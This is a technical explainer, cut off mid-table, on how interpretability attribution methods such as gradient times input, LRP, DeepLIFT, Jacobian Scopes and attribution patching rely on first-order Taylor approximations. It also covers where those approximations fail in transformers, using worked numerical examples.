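# Linear approximations behind attribution methods: Jacobians, Taylor error and its corrections

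## Derivatives, Jacobians and the parts of a transformer

An attribution method assigns each input or internal component of a neural network a share of the responsibility for an output. The network's computation involves millions or billions of learned numbers and is too long to follow by inspection, so many attribution methods approximate the network near one particular input with a linear function. The slopes of this function are the network's derivatives, and the methods use them to explain the output. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, attribution patching and several newer tools built on Jacobian matrices all work this way. The approximation takes little compute and is exact in the limit of very small changes, but researchers mostly care about larger changes, such as exchanging one name for another in a sentence or overwriting a whole internal vector. The size of the error for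 these larger changes depends on a handful of operations inside the network.

### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

For a function of one variable the derivative is the slope, and following the tangent line instead of the curve gives f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)·δ. A function of several variables has one partial derivative per variable: the slope when that variable moves and the others stay put. The gradient, written ∇f, is the vector of all these partial derivatives. Its dot product with a vector v is the directional derivative, the rate at which f changes when the inputs move together along v. Once the gradient is known, any directional derivative costs only that one inner product, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. With a scalar function M, a starting point a and a change δ, this gives the first-order Taylor approximation:

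M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ

The point a, where the derivative is taken, is the base point.

The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses the function f(x₁, x₂) = ln x₁ + x₁x₂ − sin x₂ at the point (2, 5), where its value is 11.652. The partial derivatives there are 1/x₁ + x₂ = 5.5 and x₁ − cos x₂ = 1.716. If both inputs increase by 0.1, the linear estimate of the change in f is 0.7216, and the true change is 0.7257. If both increase by 1, the estimate is 7.216, and the true change is 7.726. Making the step ten times larger increases the error from 0.004 to 0.51, more than a hundredfold.

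The error arises because the slope changes over the step. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure this change. At (2, 5) its rows are (−0.25, 1) and (1, −0.959). The diagonal entries give the rate at which each slope changes as its own variable moves. The off-diagonal 1 comes from the product x₁x₂. The slope in x₁ is steeper when x₂ is larger, so the two inputs interact. Adding the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate for the larger step brings it to 7.612, and the remaining error comes from higher derivatives. The second-order term grows with the square of the step size, and the error in the example grows at roughly that rate.

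A function with m outputs and n inputs has a gradient for each output. These gradients form the rows of an m × n matrix called the Jacobian. Multiplying the Jacobian by a change δ in the inputs gives a first-order estimate of the change in all the outputs. If the function has only one output, the Jacobian has a single row, which is the gradient of that output.

### What one backward pass computes

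A network applies its layers in order, f₁ first and f_K last. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, J_K ⋯ J₂J₁. Each factor is evaluated at the activations (the intermediate values) from the run being analyzed, so layer 9 has a different Jacobian on one sentence than on another.

Suppose the chain ends in a single number M. The leftmost factor is then one row, and a row times a matrix is again a row. If we multiply from the left, the first product gives the derivatives of M with respect to the last layer's input, the next gives those one layer further down, and so on to the bottom. One sweep therefore computes the gradients of M at every layer. This is backpropagation, or reverse-mode automatic differentiation. The program computes the product of the current row with each matrix J_k without building the matrix itself. If each product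 takes about as much computation as the layer itself, the whole calculation takes about twice as much as the original function, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). It also takes more memory, because the sweep needs the intermediate values of the forward run.

When a value feeds several later steps, its gradient is the sum of the contributions through each. In the example above, x₂ enters both the product and the sine. The product contributes 2 and the sine contributes −0.284, but the gradient contains only their sum, 1.716. An activation in a large network reaches the output by many routes, and its gradient likewise doesn't show how much their contributions cancelled.

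A full Jacobian takes much more computation than a gradient. Each backward pass starts from one output and fills one row, so m outputs need m passes. (Forward mode, which carries a change δ up through the layers, fills one column per pass, so n inputs need n passes.) In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is still the standard test model in this field, the vector passed from layer to layer has 768 entries at each position in the text, so the Jacobian between two such vectors takes 768 passes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, whose vector has 5,120 entries and would therefore need 5,120 passes. A Hessian over 768 numbers would have 589,824 entries, but most uses need only its product with one chosen vector v. Differentiating the single number ∇M·v gives this Hessian-vector product without computing the full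 matrix.

### A transformer, step by step

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. An embedding table maps each token to a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this structure.

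Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel; GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head multiplies the (normalised) stream vector x at each position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i. A softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights A_ij that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i.

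The MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a fixed function σ to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. GPT-2 uses GELU for σ, which is nearly flat for negative inputs and close to a straight line for large positive ones. A normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while the simpler RMSNorm only divides by the root mean square. One more normalisation follows the last layer, and the unembedding matrix then produces a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

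| Step | Formula | Linear in the activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an output to the stream | x + y | Yes |
| Query, key, value and output matrices | Wx | Yes |
| Attention weights | softmax of q·k | No |
| Weighting the values | Σ A_ij v_j | Only while the weights A stay fixed |
| MLP activation | σ(W₁x) | No |
| Normalisation | x / scale(x) | No, the scale depends on x |
| Unembedding | W_U x | Yes |
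| Logits to probabilities | softmax | No |

The five steps without a plain "yes" are the main nonlinearities of a transformer listed in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*. A strict count would also include the dot product of query and key, since both depend on the input. Such a product is linear in each factor when the other is held fixed. In the numerical example, the linear estimate of x₁x₂ therefore misses only δ₁δ₂, the part that appears when both factors change. The product of attention weight and value behaves the same way.

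Researchers disagree about how linear transformers are in practice. Nanda calls them "shockingly linear objects", and Elhage and colleagues stress the linear structure of the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects that addition guarantees very little. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at some layer, every later layer computes its output from an altered input, through nonlinear functions and normalisations, so the final stream is not the old one plus that vector or any simple function of it. The note adds that a network without residual connections would also count as linear by the same loose standard. The objection seems right about the architecture. The additive stream guarantees only one linear route, the direct one from an activation to the unembedding, and even there the final normalisation intervenes. Measurement is needed to tell whether the rest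 of the response is close to linear for a change of a given size.

Newer models have more of these nonlinear operations than GPT-2. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that apply RMSNorm before and after each layer and also normalise queries and keys. With normalisation after the attention layer, the heads no longer add independently to the stream, because they share a scale factor that depends on all of them. Beam has these features too. It also multiplies each head's output by a sigmoid gate computed from the input, smoothly caps the final logits at 30, and uses SwiGLU, an MLP variant that multiplies two functions of the same input. In 49 of its 52 layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 256 alternative MLPs, called "experts". Routing is the hardest of these to handle with calculus, because a slight change can swap one expert for another and make the output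 jump, and no derivative at the base point captures that jump.

### Activation patching and the notation

Activation patching measures the true effect that a linear method tries to predict for an internal activation. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from a run on another prompt, recomputes everything downstream, and records how the output changes.

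The usual example is indirect object identification, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A sentence names two people and repeats one of them, and the next word should be the other name. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should be followed by "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small, 79.7%, presumably because the right name there needs a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

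Nanda pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in a single word, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the answer is "John". The output measure M is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay the procedure out as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
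2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record M.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again with one activation set to its clean value, and record M again.

The score is the change in M from the corrupted run to the patched run, divided by the difference in M between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value of M. If M were 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after the patch, the score would be 4.5/6, or 0.75.

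Nanda did this for the residual stream at every layer and position. The two prompts are identical until the third name, which opens the main clause. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so patching positions before that name changes nothing. In the early layers, the effect is at the third name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the last token, from which the model makes its prediction.

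If M is a probability, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise M by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The logit difference avoids this. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so the constant cancels in the difference and the last of the five nonlinearities drops out. Apart from the normalisation, the logit difference is therefore a linear function of the final residual stream. It also cancels any effect that raises both names' logits equally, such as a general increase in the logits of names. However, a patch that only damages the model can still score fairly well. If it leaves both names with equal logits, M rises from −3 to 0 and the patch scores 0.5.

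Patching can run in either direction. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the clean behaviour, while noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that computes A AND B, where both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. Denoising A alone has no effect, but noising A alone turns the component off. If the component computes A OR B instead, denoising A alone turns it on and noising A alone has no effect.

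With inputs written as zeros and ones, AND is the product AB. Its slope in A is B, which is 0 at the corrupted point and 1 at the clean one. OR is A + B − AB, and its slope in A is 1 − B, which is 1 at the corrupted point and 0 at the clean one. A linear estimate for the same component can therefore be zero or large depending on the base point, and papers differ on which point they use. Nanda's main presentation takes the gradient on the corrupted run.

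The following symbols, close to those of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, cover both directions:

- a is the activation's value in the base run, the run that receives the patch. It is also the base point of the derivative, unless stated otherwise.
- δ is the change, so the patched value is a + δ. In denoising, δ is the clean value minus the corrupted one.
- M is the scalar output measure as a function of this one activation, with the prompt and everything upstream as in the base run and everything downstream free to change.
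- Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) is the true effect, which patching measures.
- Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ is the first-order estimate of it.

Computing each Δ requires a separate forward run. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so computing Δ for each of them at every token position can take hundreds of thousands of runs for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching computes Δ̂ for all of them from one backward pass.

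## Gradient times input

Researchers first developed gradient-based attribution for image classifiers. An early method, the saliency map, colours each pixel by the absolute value of the class score's partial derivative with respect to that pixel. This measures sensitivity, or how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that multiplying the derivative by the pixel's value gives much clearer maps. They also pointed out that the product is a first-order Taylor estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero.

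### Sensitivity and attribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and attribution with two investments that grow to a total capital of C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. Sensitivity is the quantity to use for deciding what to change. Here it is the gradient, (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Attribution divides up a result that already exists. If the investor put in $100,000 and $1,000, the products of gradient and input are $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the capital came from the first investment.

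For a network output f and an input x, the approximation is

f(x) − f(0) ≈ ∇f(x)·x = Σ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the report's notation, the base point a is x and the change δ is −x, so the attributions sum to −Δ̂, the estimated drop in the output. Each term of the sum also estimates the drop from setting only that input to zero. Ancona and colleagues note that the true drop is xᵢ times the average of the partial derivative with respect to that input between 0 and xᵢ. The estimate for a single input is therefore exact whenever the partial derivative at x equals this average.

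Gradient times input can give the exact effect of zeroing each input alone, yet its attributions may not sum to the effect of zeroing them all together. For example, if f = x₁x₂, zeroing either input at (2, 5) lowers f by 10, and each input gets an attribution of 10. Zeroing both also lowers f by 10, but the attributions sum to 20.

For text, the input is a token's embedding vector, and the token's attribution is the dot product of that vector with its gradient. A zero baseline is less natural here than for images, because an all-zero embedding doesn't correspond to any word, while a black pixel can occur in a real image.

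### When the estimate is exact

If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere and w·x is exactly f(x) − f(0). The attributions are then correct for every input and every group of inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that attributions can be correct for every group only when the model behaves linearly.

The estimate for the whole input is exact for a much larger class of functions. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs max(0, z), so it passes positive numbers unchanged and blocks negative ones. Consider a network of weight matrices and ReLUs with no biases, the constants that a layer normally adds to its weighted sums. The proof takes four steps:

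1. Multiplying x by a positive number k multiplies Wx by k.
2. A positive factor doesn't change the sign of z, so ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z).
3. Every layer therefore passes the factor on to the next, and f(kx) = k·f(x).
4. Differentiating both sides with respect to k gives ∇f(kx)·x = f(x), and setting k = 1 gives f(x) = ∇f(x)·x.

This is a case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The theorem requires f to be differentiable at x, which can fail only when the input to some ReLU is exactly zero. Since f(0) = 0 without biases, the attributions also sum to f(x) − f(0). In general, if f(kx) = kᵖf(x), then ∇f(x)·x = p·f(x). The product x₁x₂ has p = 2, which is why its attributions above sum to twice its value.

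The same result follows from the pattern of which ReLUs are on. While that pattern is fixed, the network acts as a single matrix, and scaling the whole input towards zero never changes the pattern. But zeroing one input can change it. For f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 2), the attributions are 3 and −2, which sum to the correct output, 1. Setting x₁ to zero turns the ReLU off and lowers the output by 1, not by the 3 attributed to x₁.

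*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses the theorem to design networks. Without a bias in any layer, gradient times input gives the same answer as integrated gradients (the average gradient along a path, here starting from zero) in a single backward pass. Most existing models don't meet this restriction.

### Biases and saturation

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extend the identity to ReLU networks with biases by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input. Scaling x and all the biases together scales the output, so

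f(x) = ∇ₓf(x)·x + ∇_b f(x)·b

where b is the vector of all biases. The second term is what gradient times input leaves out of f(x). It isn't quite the error in the effect of zeroing the input, because f(0) may contain biases too. Subtracting the same identity at zero gives that error as (∇_b f(x) − ∇_b f(0))·b. A bias contributes to it only if its gradient differs between x and 0, which requires some ReLU to switch on the way. A constant added to the final output does no harm.

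The standard example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Srinivas and Fleuret take from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1, so the gradient and the attribution are both 0, even though the input is responsible for the entire change f(2) − f(0) = 1. Using the gradient at 0 instead gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is too large by 1. In the formula above, the inner bias has gradient 0 at x = 2 and −1 at x = 0, and this difference accounts for the whole error. Srinivas and Fleuret would instead attribute the output of 1 to the outer bias, which decomposes f(2) exactly but doesn't show what the input did.

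*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example of the opposite error. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0.1 for an input of 10.1, but gradient times input is 10.1. The attribution is 0 for inputs just below 10, so a tiny increase past 10 makes the attribution jump by about 10.

They also give a two-input version of the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). Both attributions are 0, and removing either input alone does leave the output at 1. This is the OR case from activation patching. The linear estimate is correct for each single intervention but misses the effect of removing both inputs, which lowers the output to 0. Checking the estimate against single interventions would therefore not reveal the problem.

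Smooth activation functions add errors even without biases. The tangent to such a function generally doesn't pass through the origin, and Srinivas and Fleuret treat its intercept as an implicit bias. For the GELU function in GPT-2, the output at an input of 1 is 0.841, while slope times input is 1.083. At −1, the output is −0.159, while slope times input is +0.083, which has the wrong sign.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

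Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't look like a gradient method. It starts with the output score and passes it down the network, with each unit dividing its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum. If unit i has activation aᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ into unit j, the rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the weighted sum into j, including its bias. The variant ε-LRP adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

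For ReLU networks, this rule is equivalent to gradient times input, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016. An active ReLU has activation aⱼ = zⱼ. Suppose its relevance is aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to aⱼ. Then aⱼ cancels the denominator zⱼ, leaving Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ, where the sum is the gradient at i by the chain rule. An inactive ReLU has zero relevance and passes back zero gradient. The same argument applies at each layer down to the input.

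DeepLIFT replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity with a slope measured between two runs of the network, one on the actual input and one on a reference input chosen by the user, such as a black image. This slope is the change in the nonlinearity's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT then multiplies the slopes backwards as in the chain rule. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 with reference 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its slope is ½. The two minus signs cancel, so the overall slope is also ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives the correct attribution of 1.

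Ancona and colleagues put the methods into one form. Each multiplies the input, or its difference from the reference, by a gradient computed with a modified slope at the nonlinearities:

| Method | Slope at a nonlinearity σ |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | σ′(z) |
| ε-LRP | σ(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (σ(z) − σ(z̄))/(z − z̄), with z̄ from the reference run |

ε-LRP equals gradient times input if all nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε is negligible and the denominator includes the biases, which need not be zero. ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no biases and σ(0) = 0, which is true of tanh as well as ReLU. All three methods coincide only in bias-free ReLU networks with a zero reference. With sigmoid units, σ(0) is ½, so σ(z)/z becomes very large near z = 0, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP no longer gave meaningful results.

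In a test on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect whether two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG, occurred together. DeepLIFT highlighted both, but gradient times input missed GATA. However, for min(x₁, x₂) with a zero reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, although both matter. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT splits the interaction term δ₁δ₂ of a product equally between the two factors, but the Rescale rule alone doesn't handle multiplication. Ancona and colleagues found that it failed on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. Transformers also use multiplication, of attention weights by values, in every layer.

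### Tests of gradient explanations

Ancona and colleagues tested how well attributions predict the effect of removing features. They zeroed random sets of n input features and correlated the resulting drop in output with the sum of the features' attributions, using 100 sets for each n and averaging over a thousand inputs per dataset. On a shallow network for classifying film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was close to perfect for almost every n, so the network was nearly linear in practice. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient methods were poor even at predicting the sign of an effect.

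Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a better-known but less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that an explanation of a trained model should change if the model's weights do. They replaced the weights with random ones, either progressively from the top layer down or in a single layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% training accuracy and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks. They used Inception V3 and smaller networks for images of digits and clothing.

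The plain gradient passed the weight randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after many layers were randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline comes from the input factor, since a pixel with value 0 gets attribution 0 in any network.

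Sundararajan and Taly had already disputed the treatment of signs in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier workshop version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They showed that integrated gradients passes the test if the attributions keep their signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds this test. A digit image contains only the digit, so the correct map for a trained network may resemble the map for a random one. They built tasks without this overlap, such as labeling a pair of photographs by the content of only one, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed the test.

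Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that the test favours noisy maps, because two unrelated ones have almost no structural similarity. They also found that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the lower layers' activation pattern intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. When they covered image regions with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which nearly reverses the original ranking.

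Failing the original test is still a reason to examine a method closely, but passing it is only weak evidence for the method. The test does not measure whether Δ̂ is close to Δ. For example, a bias-free ReLU network satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x whether its weights are random or trained.

### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, return to sensitivity and apply it to language models. Let y be the final hidden state at the last position, after normalisation, and let Jₜ be the Jacobian of y with respect to the embedding of token t. They choose a vector v in the space of y and score each token by the length of the projected Jacobian, ‖vᵀJₜ‖. This is the largest first-order change in y along v per unit of change in the embedding. One backward pass from the single number v·y gives the scores for all tokens. The three variants differ in v:

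- **Semantic Scope** uses the unembedding vector of a chosen token. The score is then the length of the gradient of that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole predicted distribution most. The change in distribution, measured by KL divergence, has zero slope at the unperturbed input, so its leading term is quadratic. The matrix of that term is JₜᵀFJₜ, where F depends only on the unembedding matrix and the predicted probabilities, and v is the top eigenvector of F. No second derivatives of the network enter.
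- **Temperature Scope** uses y divided by its own length. The score measures the effect on the length of y, which multiplies all the logits and so controls how confident the prediction is.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets: LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, and German–English translation. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the change in the correct token's log-probability. More negative numbers mean the method found more important tokens.

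| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.50 | −1.34 |
| Input × gradient (length) | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.78 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −1.78 | −0.99 |
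| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.81 | −1.20 |

The best Scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.029 to 0.162. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other, translation with Gemma-3 4B. That exception disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros, so it may reflect the choice of replacement more than the model.

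Gradient times input approximates the effect of zeroing embeddings, but the baseline here is the length of the elementwise product of embedding and gradient, not the signed sum that estimates Δ. This makes its lack of an advantage less surprising. The closest comparison is with Semantic Scope, which uses the same gradient without the input factor. Semantic Scope does better in six of the twelve combinations and worse in the other six. The gains of the other two Scopes therefore seem to come from the choice of v, not from dropping the input.

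The benchmark also requires only a good ranking of tokens. A method can rank the important tokens first and still badly misestimate the size of their effects. Liu and colleagues themselves describe the scores as valid in the linear neighbourhood of the input.

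## Attribution patching: estimating every intervention from one backward pass

Attribution patching applies the first-order estimate to activations inside the network. Nanda developed it with colleagues at Anthropic as a fast approximation to activation patching.

### Derivation and algorithm

Take one activation, such as the output of one attention head at one token position, and move it in a straight line from a to a + δ. The output measure along the way is M(a + tδ), with t going from 0 to 1. The true effect Δ is the change in M over the whole step, while the estimate Δ̂ = ∇M(a)·δ is the slope at t = 0, extended to t = 1. For clean activations going into a corrupted run, the steps are:

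1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store all activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, store all activations and compute M.
3. Backpropagate from M through the corrupted run and store the gradient with respect to each activation. (Training code usually keeps only the gradients of the weights.)
4. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

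Suppose a head's output has only two entries, which differ between the two prompts by (0.4, −0.2), and the gradient is (3, 1). The head's score is then 0.4 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. If M is −3 on the corrupted prompt and 3 on the clean one, the gap is 6, and patching the head would restore an estimated sixth of it.

Most later work patches in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, which requires the gradient on the clean run instead. The replacement value can also be zero, in which case δ = −a and the score is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Nanda multiplies attention weights by their gradients in this way, which needs no corrupted prompt. But without a second prompt to control for shared processing, the scores also pick up heads that only help the model recognise that a name should come next.

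Replacing a neuron's value before its activation function has the same true effect as replacing it after, but taking the derivative at these two points can give different estimates. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use the value after the function because M is closer to linear in it. For example, suppose a GELU neuron's input goes from −1 to 1 and M equals the neuron's output. M then rises by exactly 1. The derivative with respect to the output gives an estimate of 1, while the derivative with respect to the input gives −0.17, because GELU slopes slightly downwards at −1.

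### How much compute it saves

Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much compute as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. By the same calculation, it is about 7.7 million times faster for single neurons.

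Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together and then patch only the important heads at each position separately. The first stage would take 1,200 runs, still 300 times the compute of attribution patching. The gap widens with model size. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt.

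### Which scores can be added up

Since Δ̂ is linear in δ, a component's score is the sum of its parts' scores. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the layer's score is the sum of the heads' scores. A head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position.

Adding scores to estimate the effect of a joint patch doesn't work for components in different layers. Suppose a head in layer 7 outputs u, a head in layer 8 copies it, and M is the copy. If the patch changes u from 0 to 1, both heads get a score of 1, but patching both together raises M by 1, not 2. The gradient at the first head already includes the path through the second. Because everything in this example is linear, both scores are exact, so approximation error doesn't cause the double counting.

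Within a layer, the estimates add up exactly, but the true effects may not. Zhang and Wang note that patching components i and j together adds a term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the part of the Hessian that links them. Measuring this term for every pair of n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products.

### Accuracy on GPT-2 small

Nanda compared Δ̂ with Δ on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for each head's output, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for most whole layers. They were bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, although the residual stream scores still showed roughly where the information was.

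The size of the change explains much of this. A single head's output is a small part of the residual stream, while a patch to the stream replaces the whole vector. Relative size matters because the model normalises the stream. Nanda's explanation for the first MLP is that later layers use its output much as they would use the token embedding. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, and training does little to make the model behave smoothly between their embeddings.

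Another discrepancy involved backup heads, which take over when a head that copies the correct name stops working. The nonlinear effects in these heads roughly cancel over the full step from corrupted to clean, but the slope at the start isn't zero, so attribution patching marks them as important when exact patching doesn't. This is an error in the estimate of Δ, but it may help a researcher find the relevant heads.

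These results come from one task in one small model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of component in Pythia-70M, another small model. The estimates were generally good but too small for the first MLP and the early residual stream.

### From components to connections

Patching a head shows that its output matters but not which later components use it. To find out, an experimenter can patch a single connection, or edge, so that a later component v receives the new output of an earlier component u while every other component still receives u's old output. There are far more edges than components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 28,512 edges from one head to the query, key or value input of a head in a later layer.

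The residual stream makes the linear estimate cheap here too. The input to v is a sum of earlier outputs, so a change in that input has the same effect whichever component it came from. All edges into v therefore share one gradient:

Δ̂(u → v) = ∇ᵥM · δᵤ

Here δᵤ is the change in u's output and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v. This gradient must include only the effect through v, as if v had its own copy of the stream as input. Nanda treats the normalisation scale before v as a constant. With these gradients, one matrix multiplication gives the scores of all edges between two groups of components. Patching a single edge is also a smaller change than patching a whole component, which should make the approximation more accurate.

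*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned this into a method for finding circuits, the subgraphs of a network that carry out a particular task. The method, edge attribution patching, computes Δ̂ for every edge, averages the absolute values over many pairs of prompts and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. Taking absolute values first prevents positive effects on some prompts from cancelling negative effects on others.

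The method can fail completely for some choices of M. Circuit research often uses the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones. As with Fisher Scope, the slope of this measure is zero at the unpatched run, so every edge gets a score of 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific measures such as the logit difference. A later variant in *Beyond Patching* (2026) can use KL divergence because it averages gradients along a path.

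### Poor estimates and good rankings

Syed and colleagues compared their method with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the graph and removes each edge whose exact patch changes the output measure by less than a threshold. They used three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand: identifying indirect objects, completing Python docstrings, and a "greater than" task with years. For each method, they varied the number of edges kept and plotted the share of the known circuit's edges it kept against the share of other edges it kept. Edge attribution patching had the largest area under this curve on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence was better on the third.

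The estimates themselves were poor. On the docstring task, where the four-layer model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, the R² between estimated and true effects was 0.27. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, so Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

The low slope mostly reflects how weakly the estimated and true effects agree, so it doesn't establish overestimation. In a least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27 = 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02, which means the estimated and true effects vary by almost the same amount. The evidence of overestimation is better for particular edges. When Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from clean to corrupted for the worst outliers, M rose steeply at first and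 then levelled off. These edges came from the embeddings, and a mixture of two embeddings is an unusual input for the rest of the model.

A few large errors can ruin R² and leave the selection of edges intact. Here is a made-up example with three edges inside the circuit and three outside:

| Edge | In the circuit? | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 4.00 |
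| 3 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | No | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 6 | No | 0.00 | 0.05 |

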